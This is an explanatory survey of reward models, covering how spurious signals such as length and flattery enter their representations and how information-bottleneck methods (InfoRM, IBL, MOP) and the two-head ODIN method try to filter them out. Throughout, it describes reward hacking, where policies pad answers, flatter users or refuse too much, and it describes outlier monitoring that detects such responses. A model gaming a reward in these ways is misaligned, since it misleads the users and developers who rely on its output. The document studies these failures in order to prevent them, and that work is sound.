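# Filtering spurious signals from reward model representations

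## What is a spurious signal in a reward model, and how does it get into the representation?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these numbers to train chat assistants. The network computes the number from a *representation*, a vector of hidden activations that condenses the text. Besides quality, this vector encodes features such as the response's length, its formatting, how confident it sounds, and whether it flatters the user, and some of this information affects the score. A *spurious signal* is a feature that correlates with people's preferences in the training data but is not a reason for them. Since about 2024, researchers have proposed various methods for filtering such signals out of the representation so that the score no longer depends on them.

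### Preference pairs and the standard reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then collect preference pairs, each containing a prompt $x$, the response an annotator preferred ($y_w$) and the one the annotator rejected ($y_l$). They fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to these pairs. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its responses score higher.

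The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotators' actual choices:

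$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a reward model. A fine-tuned language model, the *backbone*, produces the representation $h = f(x,y)$, and a *reward head*, typically a single linear layer, maps $h$ to the score. Leaving out a constant, the score is $r = w^\top h$, where $w$ is a vector of learned weights.

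Developers have replaced scalar models of this kind in some settings. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they often use the result of that check as the reward. For open-ended tasks, some now prefer a language model that writes out a judgment. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that works through detailed rubrics. But scalar models are faster, which matters when a developer has to rank or filter millions of responses. In one comparison in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), they took 18.7 seconds per thousand samples, while a generative model took 92.5. Developers also still use scalar models to train policies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a base model into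 an assistant, ends with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available scalar model. The developers put this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit a reward that they expect to be exploitable.

### Why the loss picks up anything that predicts the label

The gradient of the loss shows where the trouble starts. For a single pair, with $p$ the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice,

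$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,(h_w - h_l)$$

Each training step therefore adds to the weights a multiple of the difference between the preferred response's representation and the rejected one's. This update does not distinguish correctness from length. If some direction in $h$ correlates with length, and preferred responses tend to be longer, the weight along that direction grows until the model's predictions account for the pattern. The same error signal also propagates back into the backbone and strengthens the features the head already uses.

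This can only happen if $h$ already encodes the feature, and it usually does. Yang and colleagues point out that the reward model inherits signals that the fine-tuned language model already encodes, including ones with no bearing on preference. This is to be expected, because tone, layout and position in the text help a network predict the next word.

A reward model can learn to favor length from its preference data. *Rufus-Air* reports that, after degenerate examples were removed, preferred responses were longer on average in all three public preference datasets it measured: 1,055 tokens (word pieces) against 624 in Arena Human Preference, 439 against 373 in HelpSteer3, and 79 against 73 in HH-RLHF. A model can therefore lower its loss by favoring longer responses. The averages don't show that annotators like length for its own sake, because longer answers may contain more information, and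 length is sometimes a good reason to prefer a response.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove spurious signals. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats spurious correlation as part of a reward model's irreducible error. If annotators favor responses that flatter them, some of their labels are wrong, and a larger sample contains the same bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that even with careful annotators, many reward functions explain the same set of comparisons, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Cleaning the labels doesn't help in this second case, because they are correct but ambiguous.

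### How a policy exploits the error

Suppose a reward model has learned to score a response by its quality plus 0.5 for every hundred words.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 200 | 3.0 |
| B, worse | 1 | 500 | 3.5 |
| A, padded with filler | 2 | 500 | 4.5 |

The model ranks B above A, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a probability of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ of being preferred. If the model had scored quality alone, A would have been preferred with probability 0.73. Optimization makes this seemingly mild error on one pair much worse.

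The usual objective for the policy $\pi$ is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The penalty term is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the distribution $P$ has moved from $Q$. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as $P$ puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under $Q$. The solution has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

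If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the optimized policy multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5 \approx 148$, so it writes the worse answer more than 99% of the time. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. The divergence between the two policies is about 0.65 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), so the penalty is 0.065, while expected reward rises by 0.25. A policy that could also write the padded version of A would do that instead, and would then keep padding, because every further 200 words add as much reward as one unit of quality.

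This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its predicted reward without getting better by the true standard. For example, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its answers grew longer. A variant of the training that restrained length reached comparable performance with significantly fewer tokens, so at least part of the growth was probably padding.

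Reward models can learn to favor flattery in the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that learn to give high scores for agreeing with the user, which the policy then does more often, whether or not the user is right. A reward model can also learn the opposite of the bias one would expect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models and found that an older one favored verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalized them. If two answers are equally correct, penalizing the longer one is as spurious as rewarding it.

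### The wanted and the unwanted path

Yang and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another.

```
                     +--> causal factors ------(wanted)----> score
                     |    (correctness, relevance)             ^
prompt + response ---+                                         |
                     |                                         |
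                     +--> non-causal factors --(unwanted)------+
                          (length, flattery, style)
```

A standard reward model leaves both paths open because its head takes all of $h$ as input. A filter tries to cut the lower path. Wang and colleagues draw a related graph for the labels, in which the annotator's choice depends on the true reward and directly on the spurious factor. The reward model then learns this dependence too, because it is trained only to predict the choice.

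The property a filter aims for is *counterfactual invariance*. Write $Z$ for the spurious attribute and $T(z)$ for the prompt and response as they would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Changing only the attribute should not change the score. The reward model in the example fails this requirement, because padding A from 200 to 500 words raises its score from 3.0 to 4.5.

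Checking the equation directly requires a second version of each response that differs only in length, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such versions are very hard to produce. They instead use a weaker condition, statistical independence, which requires the distribution of scores to be the same at every length. Under their causal graph, invariance implies independence, but independence doesn't imply invariance. A model could pass the independence check and still respond to length on every prompt if it scored padded responses higher on some prompts and equally lower on others. The first implication can also fail, because a perfectly invariant score will still correlate with length if good answers are longer in the data.

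Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries no further information about the expected true reward once the prompt and all the other features are known. This definition is easier to connect to data than a counterfactual one, but whether a feature counts as spurious then depends on which responses one examines and which features one lists. They accept that length may count as relevant under this definition simply because it correlates with true reward in the sample.

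### How much a representation carries

Filtering methods also need a way to express how much $h$ contains about something. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Suppose that exactly one response in every preference pair opens with "Yes, you are right", and that annotators prefer that response 80% of the time. Without seeing the pair, we would think either response equally likely to be preferred, so the uncertainty about the label is 0.69 nats. Knowing which response has the opening reduces it to 0.50 nats. The mutual information between the opening and the label is the difference, 0.19 nats.

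Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information captures dependence of any shape, but it doesn't distinguish a reason for the label from something that merely accompanies one. Those 0.19 nats therefore count as information about the label, which is a problem for any method, chiefly the information bottleneck, that keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest.

### Filtering compared with fixing the data or the score

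Developers can also intervene elsewhere, such as in the training data. If they pair responses of similar length, length no longer predicts the label, and the gradient stops increasing the weight on length. This works for attributes that people can measure and balance, but it requires discarding or rewriting examples.

The correction can also be applied to the score. In the example, subtracting 0.5 per hundred words would restore the right ranking, provided someone knew that the relation was linear and the coefficient was 0.5. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* uses a linear length penalty, which lowers the score of overlong responses when their raw score is positive. Li and colleagues object that subtracting a penalty creates its own incentive, because the policy can gain reward by being brief whether or not it does the task. They instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length.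 Both methods leave the reward model's representation unchanged, and both require a way to compute the attribute, which is simple for length but harder for flattery, which has no equivalent of a word count.

Filtering changes $h$, or the part of it that the head can read. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) treats the text as produced by spurious and non-spurious hidden variables, identifies the non-spurious ones first, and trains the reward on those alone. Fein and colleagues argue that working on activations has a practical advantage over a length penalty because it can correct a bias without specifying the exact relation between length and reward. However, nobody can directly see whether a direction in activation space represents length and nothing else.

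### Testing whether a filter worked

The easiest test to run is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Researchers measure it in distribution, on held-out pairs from the training source, and out of distribution, on pairs from elsewhere, where a spurious correlation may no longer hold. The standard reward model that Yang and colleagues trained on dialogue scored 70.6% on held-out pairs and averaged 59.7% across four other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Such a drop is at most weak evidence that the model relies on a spurious correlation, because accuracy can also depend on how hard the datasets are. Their standard model for mathematics rose from 67.9% in distribution to 83.0% out of distribution, presumably because the other datasets were easier.

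Deliberately perturbed test sets are more targeted, because the tester adds or varies one attribute and measures the effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then added it to both kinds of response in the test data with a probability of 30%. The standard model's in-distribution accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points below that of the same design trained on clean data. Fein and colleagues compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems (184 words on average) with concise correct answers (171 words) and with padded versions of the correct answers (477 words). An unbiased model should pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. Such tests clearly measure the effect of the chosen attribute but can't detect reliance on attributes that nobody thought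 to test.

The third test is to train a policy against the reward model and measure how well the policy performs, since developers ultimately care about the policy. This is straightforward in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy against their standard reward model, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, but fell from 53.3% to 50.1% on the harder MATH set and from 54.5% to 50.3% on GSM-Hard. For dialogue, they had to use another language model to compare responses, and that model may itself be biased toward longer ones.

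Policy training takes a lot of compute, and its results depend on the reinforcement learning settings as well as the reward, but pairwise accuracy can't replace it. Lamparth and colleagues explain that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies, because optimization responds to the size of the gaps between scores. For example, doubling every score doesn't change pairwise accuracy, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.

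## How does an information bottleneck filter a representation?

An information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards a representation for predicting the label and penalizes whatever else it reveals about the input. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reward models, and Miao and colleagues (2025) added tools that use the compressed representation to detect and limit reward hacking. The main attraction is that developers don't have to name the spurious signals in advance. The main weakness is that the objective uses only people's choices, not their reasons for them.

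### The objective

Let $X$ be a preference pair (the prompt with both responses), $Y$ the label showing which response the annotator preferred, and $S$ a short vector that the model computes from $X$. Training aims for

$$\max \;\; I(S;Y) \;-\; \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the bottleneck and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that scales the policy's KL penalty. The term $I(S;Y)$ measures how well the representation predicts the label, and $I(X;S \mid Y)$ measures how much the representation reveals about the pair beyond what the label already reveals.

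In the earlier example, annotators prefer the response that opens with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time. If $S$ records only which response has the opening, it holds 0.69 nats of information about the pair. Of these, 0.19 nats predict the label, and the other 0.50 are excess. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is $0.19 - 0.05 = 0.14$, which is better than the 0 an empty representation would get.

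### From the objective to a loss

Nobody can compute these two quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues replace the objective with a lower bound that a network can maximize. The derivation has three steps.

They first replace $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with $I(X;S)$. The model computes $S$ from $X$ alone, so $I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, and $I(X;S)$ is at least as large as $I(X;S \mid Y)$. The new term also penalizes predictive information, but this hardly matters at small $\beta$. The new objective with $\beta = 0.1$ has the same optimum as the original with $\beta = 0.11$.

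Next they bound $I(S;Y)$ from below. A decoder $q(y \mid s)$ predicts the label from the representation, and

$$I(S;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid s)\big]$$

where $H(Y)$, the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, is a constant. If the decoder follows the Bradley-Terry formula, maximizing the right-hand side is the same as minimizing the standard reward model loss.

Finally they bound $I(X;S)$ from above. This quantity equals the average KL divergence between $p(s \mid x)$, the distribution of the representation for one input, and $p(s)$, its distribution over all inputs. The second distribution is intractable, so they substitute a fixed one, the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The substitution can only increase the average:

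$$I(X;S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\big]$$

The representation has to be random for $p(s \mid x)$ to be a distribution. The last layer of the backbone therefore outputs a mean $\mu_k(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k(x)$ for each of the $K$ dimensions, and the model draws the representation from the corresponding Gaussian. This noise limits the information in the representation, because without it two responses with means of 0.001 and 0.002 would be perfectly distinguishable.

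Training needs gradients, and a gradient can't pass through a random draw. The *reparameterization trick* gets around this by drawing the noise separately:

$$s = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $s$ is an ordinary differentiable function of the network's outputs. A small neural network $g$ then turns $s$ into the score. Writing $x_w$ and $x_l$ for the prompt joined to the preferred and the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

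$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \beta \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) \Big]$$

Compared with a standard reward model, the additions are a wider last layer, a small decoder, one random draw per response and the penalty.

### What one dimension costs

For Gaussians the penalty has a closed form. A dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ costs

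$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big) \text{ nats}$$

A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.39) = 0.82$ nats. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 raises the penalty to 1.42 nats, since a more precise signal carries more information. An unused dimension, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response, has a penalty of 0. It outputs pure noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it.

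The penalty is an upper bound on the information a dimension carries about the response, and can exceed it. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for every response would carry no information about the response but still add 0.82 nats to the penalty. Training quickly removes this excess because doing so lowers the penalty without hurting prediction.

### How β decides which dimensions survive

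A dimension survives if it lowers the preference loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Consider again pairs in which exactly one response has some feature, let annotators prefer that response with probability $q$, and suppose that nothing else in the representation predicts the label. Let one dimension encode the feature faintly, with mean $m$ for the response that has it, mean $-m$ for the other, and standard deviation 1. Each response costs $m^2/2$, so the penalty for the pair is $\beta m^2$. For small $m$, the best decoder lowers the preference loss by $(2q-1)^2 m^2$. The dimension is worth keeping only if

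$$(2q - 1)^2 > \beta$$

Encoding the feature more strongly doesn't change the condition, because the representation can gain at most $(2q-1)^2$ nats about the label for each nat about the feature. Miao and colleagues chose $\beta$ from three values, and the thresholds for this simple case are as follows.

| $\beta$ | The feature survives if annotators prefer it more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.8% of the time |
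| 0.01 | 55.0% of the time |
| 0.001 | 51.6% of the time |

(A feature that annotators dislike equally consistently survives too, with the opposite sign.)

The penalty also limits the total information a representation can carry. A model that ignored its input would have a preference loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and no penalty, so a trained model whose total loss is no higher can use at most $0.69/\beta$ nats per pair on average. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is 6.9 nats, or 0.027 nats per dimension when spread over two responses with 128 dimensions each. At the optimum, most dimensions must therefore carry almost no information. In the 2024 experiments, 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$ gave the best policies among the settings tried.

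### Predictive spurious signals pass through

Miao and colleagues claim that the bottleneck filters out information irrelevant to human preferences and thereby directly addresses the cause of reward hacking. But the objective has no term for actual human preferences, only for the labels, so it is designed to keep features that correlate with the labels. These include spurious features, which they define as ones that "correlate with the ranking labels but are irrelevant to actual human preferences".

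The bottleneck can keep a spurious feature while removing a good reason for a preference. For the flattering opening, $q = 0.8$ makes the left-hand side of the condition 0.36, so the bottleneck keeps the feature at all three values of $\beta$. Suppose annotators notice a subtle factual correction often enough to prefer the corrected answer 60% of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.04, so the bottleneck removes this feature at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who raised $\beta$ above 0.36 to remove the flattery would first lose every good reason that predicts the labels less reliably. The same applies to length if preferred responses are reliably longer.

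Compression can still remove a lot:

- Details that don't predict the label at all, such as a name that happens to occur in a few preferred responses. A large network can memorize these, and memorizing them uses up information.
- Spurious signals that predict the label only weakly.
- Signals that are redundant. If longer answers win only because they are more informative, and another dimension already encodes how informative they are, length adds nothing to the prediction and the penalty removes it. Length is much easier for a network to compute than informativeness, though, and as long as the better signal is noisy, length remains useful.
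- Unnecessary precision. The model might keep a rough sense of which response is longer and lose the exact word count.

Research on bottlenecks outside reward modeling has found the same limit. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) argues that generalizing to new settings requires both a bottleneck, which filters out features less correlated with the label, and the principle of invariance, which favors features whose correlation with the label is stable across settings, even if it is small. InfoRM uses only the bottleneck, and its training data isn't divided into settings that could be compared to see whether a spurious correlation changes.

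Compression can even favor the wrong feature. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) constructs an example with a stable feature that takes six values and a spurious feature that takes two values in each of two training settings, or four in total. During training, the sign of the spurious feature always matches the label. The spurious feature takes fewer bits to encode because it has fewer values, and the learned predictor relies on it. The predictor then gets every case wrong in a third setting, where the sign flips. Length and tone may well also take fewer bits to encode than correctness.

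### The generalization argument

The theoretical case for InfoRM is a bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In both papers, the expected gap is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{L}{2}\log\frac{1}{\eta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log I(X;S)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma$ describes the spread of the loss, $L$ is the number of layers that lose information and $\eta$ is a constant below 1. Less information about the input means a smaller gap. (The logarithm in front of $I(X;S)$ is probably a misprint. As printed, the expression under the root would be negative for a representation holding less than one nat, and the papers go on to bound it by $\log|S|$, the usual bound on $I(X;S)$ itself.)

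This is a reasonable argument against overfitting, but the bound compares training data with new data from the same distribution. If annotators favor longer responses in both, a model that relies on length shows no generalization gap. During reinforcement learning, the policy moves away from that distribution and the spurious correlation becomes harmful, but the bound doesn't cover this case.

### Accuracy and simulated training

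If the bottleneck mostly prevents overfitting, it should help moderately and broadly, with no particular advantage on tests of style. The accuracy figures fit this pattern. Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM and a standard reward model on four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same data. With Llama2-7B, for example, InfoRM scored 73.7% on the helpfulness pairs and the standard model scored 73.6%. InfoRM scored higher on four other benchmarks with every language model, by 2.0 points on average. The largest gain was 6.2 points, on TruthfulQA with Llama2-7B. The smallest gains, between 0.4 and 1.2 points, were on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and detect subtle errors.

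The 2024 paper also reports simulations in which a large reward model stood in for the human annotator, so the true standard was known. The large model labeled 20,000 pairs, and the experimenters trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each small model. With the standard reward model, the large model's score for the policy eventually fell while the small model's score kept rising, a classic case of reward hacking. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. The difference was greater when the experimenters mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators.

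These results are encouraging, but random mislabeling is an easy case for a bottleneck. To fit random errors, the model must memorize details of individual pairs, which the penalty discourages. The simulations didn't include annotators who consistently favor a spurious feature. Under the condition above, a bottleneck should help much less in that case.

The direct evidence on length comes from Miao and colleagues, who found across a dozen datasets that policies trained against InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than policies trained against the standard model. They take this as proof that the bottleneck filters out length. The shorter answers could also have a simpler cause, because repetitive text is one of the forms of reward hacking they describe, and anything that prevents such repetition will shorten answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic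 Guidance* (2025) included InfoRM among its baselines and reported that every baseline's scores had a correlation with length above 0.468, so InfoRM had not removed the length signal there.

### Hacked responses as outliers

The most distinctive part of the 2025 extension is based on where responses lie in the compressed space. Miao and colleagues generated responses with the policy before and after reinforcement learning, recorded their representations, and used GPT-4 to mark which of the later responses were hacked. The hacked responses lay far from the cluster of earlier responses, while the normal ones lay within it. This held for all four language models on 15 datasets. In the standard reward model's representation, outliers were often not hacked responses.

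This is plausible because InfoRM's penalty pulls the representations of training responses toward a compact Gaussian distribution, but nothing in training keeps the representations of unfamiliar responses there.

To measure how far out a response lies, they use the *Mahalanobis distance*. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of the original responses' representations,

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

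Mahalanobis distance measures displacement relative to how much the original responses vary in that direction. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a displacement of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the first axis and 5 along the second. Euclidean distance would be 0.5 in both cases, and in a test with Llama2-7B it failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones. The 2024 paper used a cruder measure, the Cluster Separation Index, which groups the new responses into clusters and finds the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest original response. It then adds up these distances, weighting each by the cluster's size.

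A large distance means that a response is unusual, but unusual responses may be less closely linked to hacking than GPT-4's labels suggest. GPT-4 was told to call a response hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or wandered off topic, all of which are conspicuous. A confident wrong answer or a flattering one wouldn't count as hacked under these criteria, and its distance could well be small if the original policy already wrote some like it.

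### IBL: penalizing distance during training

The extension turns this distance into a penalty, called *information bottleneck latent regularization* (IBL). The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x) - \gamma\, D_M(s)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt with the policy's response and $s$ its representation. If the original representations are Gaussian in 128 dimensions, a typical response lies at a distance of about 11. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the setting that worked best, it loses 1.1 points of reward, while a response at distance 30 loses 3.0. The usual KL penalty also discourages harmless changes of wording. IBL leaves the policy free to write differently as long as the reward model's representation of the response stays in familiar territory.

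Miao and colleagues justify IBL as a form of pessimism. Suppose that the score is linear, $\theta^\top h$, and that preference data pins down the weights $\theta$ only to within some region around the estimate $\hat\theta$. The lowest score that any weights in the region would give a response is

$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

where $B$ sets the size of the region. After centering on the mean of the original responses, the second term is the IBL penalty. A policy trained this way earns little from responses that the preference data says little about.

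The proof makes strong assumptions, including a linear decoder, whereas InfoRM's decoder is a neural network. It also treats preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from the same distribution, and if that were strictly true, no reward model could tell them apart. A more serious limitation is that the region accounts only for uncertainty from having too little data. If the labels favor length, more data will shrink the region around the wrong weights. IBL would then limit how far a policy can push length beyond the original policy's range, but longer answers within that range would still score higher.

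### MOP: counting outliers

The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) summarizes the distances in a single number that developers can track during training. If the original representations are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, their squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each new response has a $p$-value, the probability that an original response would lie at least as far out. MOP is the share of new responses with a $p$-value below a cutoff such as 0.01. With 128 dimensions, a $p$-value below 0.01 corresponds to a distance above about 13.

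In the experiments, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues used it to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, since values below 0.1 let MOP climb late in training. They also used it to stop training early, which improved the standard reward model's results enough to overtake those of the same model with a KL penalty. InfoRM may therefore also be useful for monitoring, even when developers optimize a different reward.

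The $p$-values shouldn't be taken literally. The original representations are only approximately Gaussian, and Miao and colleagues bring them closer to Gaussian by discarding the ones farthest from the center. This shrinks the estimated spread and makes everything else look more distant. MOP is best read as a relative measure, for comparing training steps or runs. A low MOP is also not independent evidence that IBL works, because IBL directly penalizes the distance that MOP is based on.

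### Results after reinforcement learning

In the main experiments, policies were trained against each reward model on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses, judging each pair once in each order. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that were wins, ties and losses for InfoRM without IBL or a KL penalty.

| Language model | Test prompts | Against the standard model | Against the standard model with a KL penalty |
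|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Helpful | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 |
| Llama2-7B | Harmless | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Helpful | 40.5 / 39.4 / 20.1 | 63.1 / 24.8 / 12.1 |
| Llama3-8B | Harmless | 69.2 / 24.3 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful | 75.5 / 15.9 / 8.6 | 70.5 / 20.4 / 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless | 68.6 / 21.9 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 |
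| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 71.1 / 15.5 / 13.4 | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 69.7 / 24.4 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 |

InfoRM clearly beat a standard reward model that had no other protection. It also won more comparisons than it lost against ensembles of reward models and against a model made by averaging the weights of several. The last column matters more, because hardly anyone would run RLHF with no restraint on the policy, and the results there depend on the prompts. On helpfulness, InfoRM won easily. On harmlessness, it was slightly ahead with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, slightly behind with Llama3-8B and well behind with Qwen2.5-7B. The results split the same way on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts, where InfoRM lost more comparisons than it won with Qwen2.5-7B (31.5% won, 35.5% lost) and Llama3-8B (24.0% won, 27.1% lost).

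Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remains on harmlessness prompts. A bottleneck would likely struggle there because annotators often prefer the response that refuses a harmful request. A cautious tone therefore predicts the label well and should pass through the filter, and a policy can exploit this by refusing too much. The papers give examples in which InfoRM reduced excessive refusal, so it probably weakens the influence of cautious tone without removing it.

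The mix of training prompts also matters. On harmlessness, InfoRM beat the standard model with a KL penalty by 44.4% to 11.4% when there were twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts. These figures are nearly identical to those in the 2024 paper, which used Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on Llama2-7B. With equal numbers of each type of prompt, the margin for Llama2-7B was only 34.9% to 28.4%.

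Adding IBL reverses the losses. On harmlessness with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM with IBL won 33.9% of comparisons against the standard model with a KL penalty and lost 27.1%. With Llama3-8B, it won 42.1% and lost 18.8%. IBL adds much less on helpfulness. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM with IBL won 28.2% of comparisons against plain InfoRM and lost 24.2%. So on harmlessness prompts, a large part of the protection comes from restraining the policy rather than filtering the representation.

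All these percentages rely on GPT-4's judgment, and the same version of GPT-4 both compared the AlpacaFarm responses and labeled the hacked ones. If it unduly favors a certain style, policies that exploit that style will win comparisons and their responses won't be labeled as hacked. The 2024 paper also notes that the win rates GPT-4 produces change with the wording of the prompt, so the closer results are weak evidence.

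## Can a reward model be trained to ignore an attribute named in advance?

If developers know which signal they want to remove, they can label it in the training data and penalize the reward model for using it, however well it predicts preferences. Researchers have tried this with length, flattery, formatting, topic words and demographic terms. An information bottleneck, by contrast, keeps any spurious signal that predicts preferences well.

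### Separate heads for quality and length

An early method of this kind, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives the reward model two linear heads that read the same representation. One outputs a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. In training, their sum replaces the usual score in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the two heads together have to explain the annotators' choices. An additional loss moves the length signal into the length head:

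$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across the training batch, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of $-1$ when the quality score has no linear relation to length and the length score rises exactly linearly with it. Another penalty, $|w_Q \cdot w_L|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward being perpendicular. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would minimize both penalties but make the quality head useless, so ODIN normalizes the weights. Before reinforcement learning, developers discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

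Chen and colleagues trained such a model, ODIN, from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 human comparisons. On test data, the correlation between its quality score and length was $-0.03$, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for a standard reward model. This loss of accuracy is small, considering that the longer response was preferred in 66% of the test pairs. Eight students also compared policies whose answers were about equally long, and they preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty.

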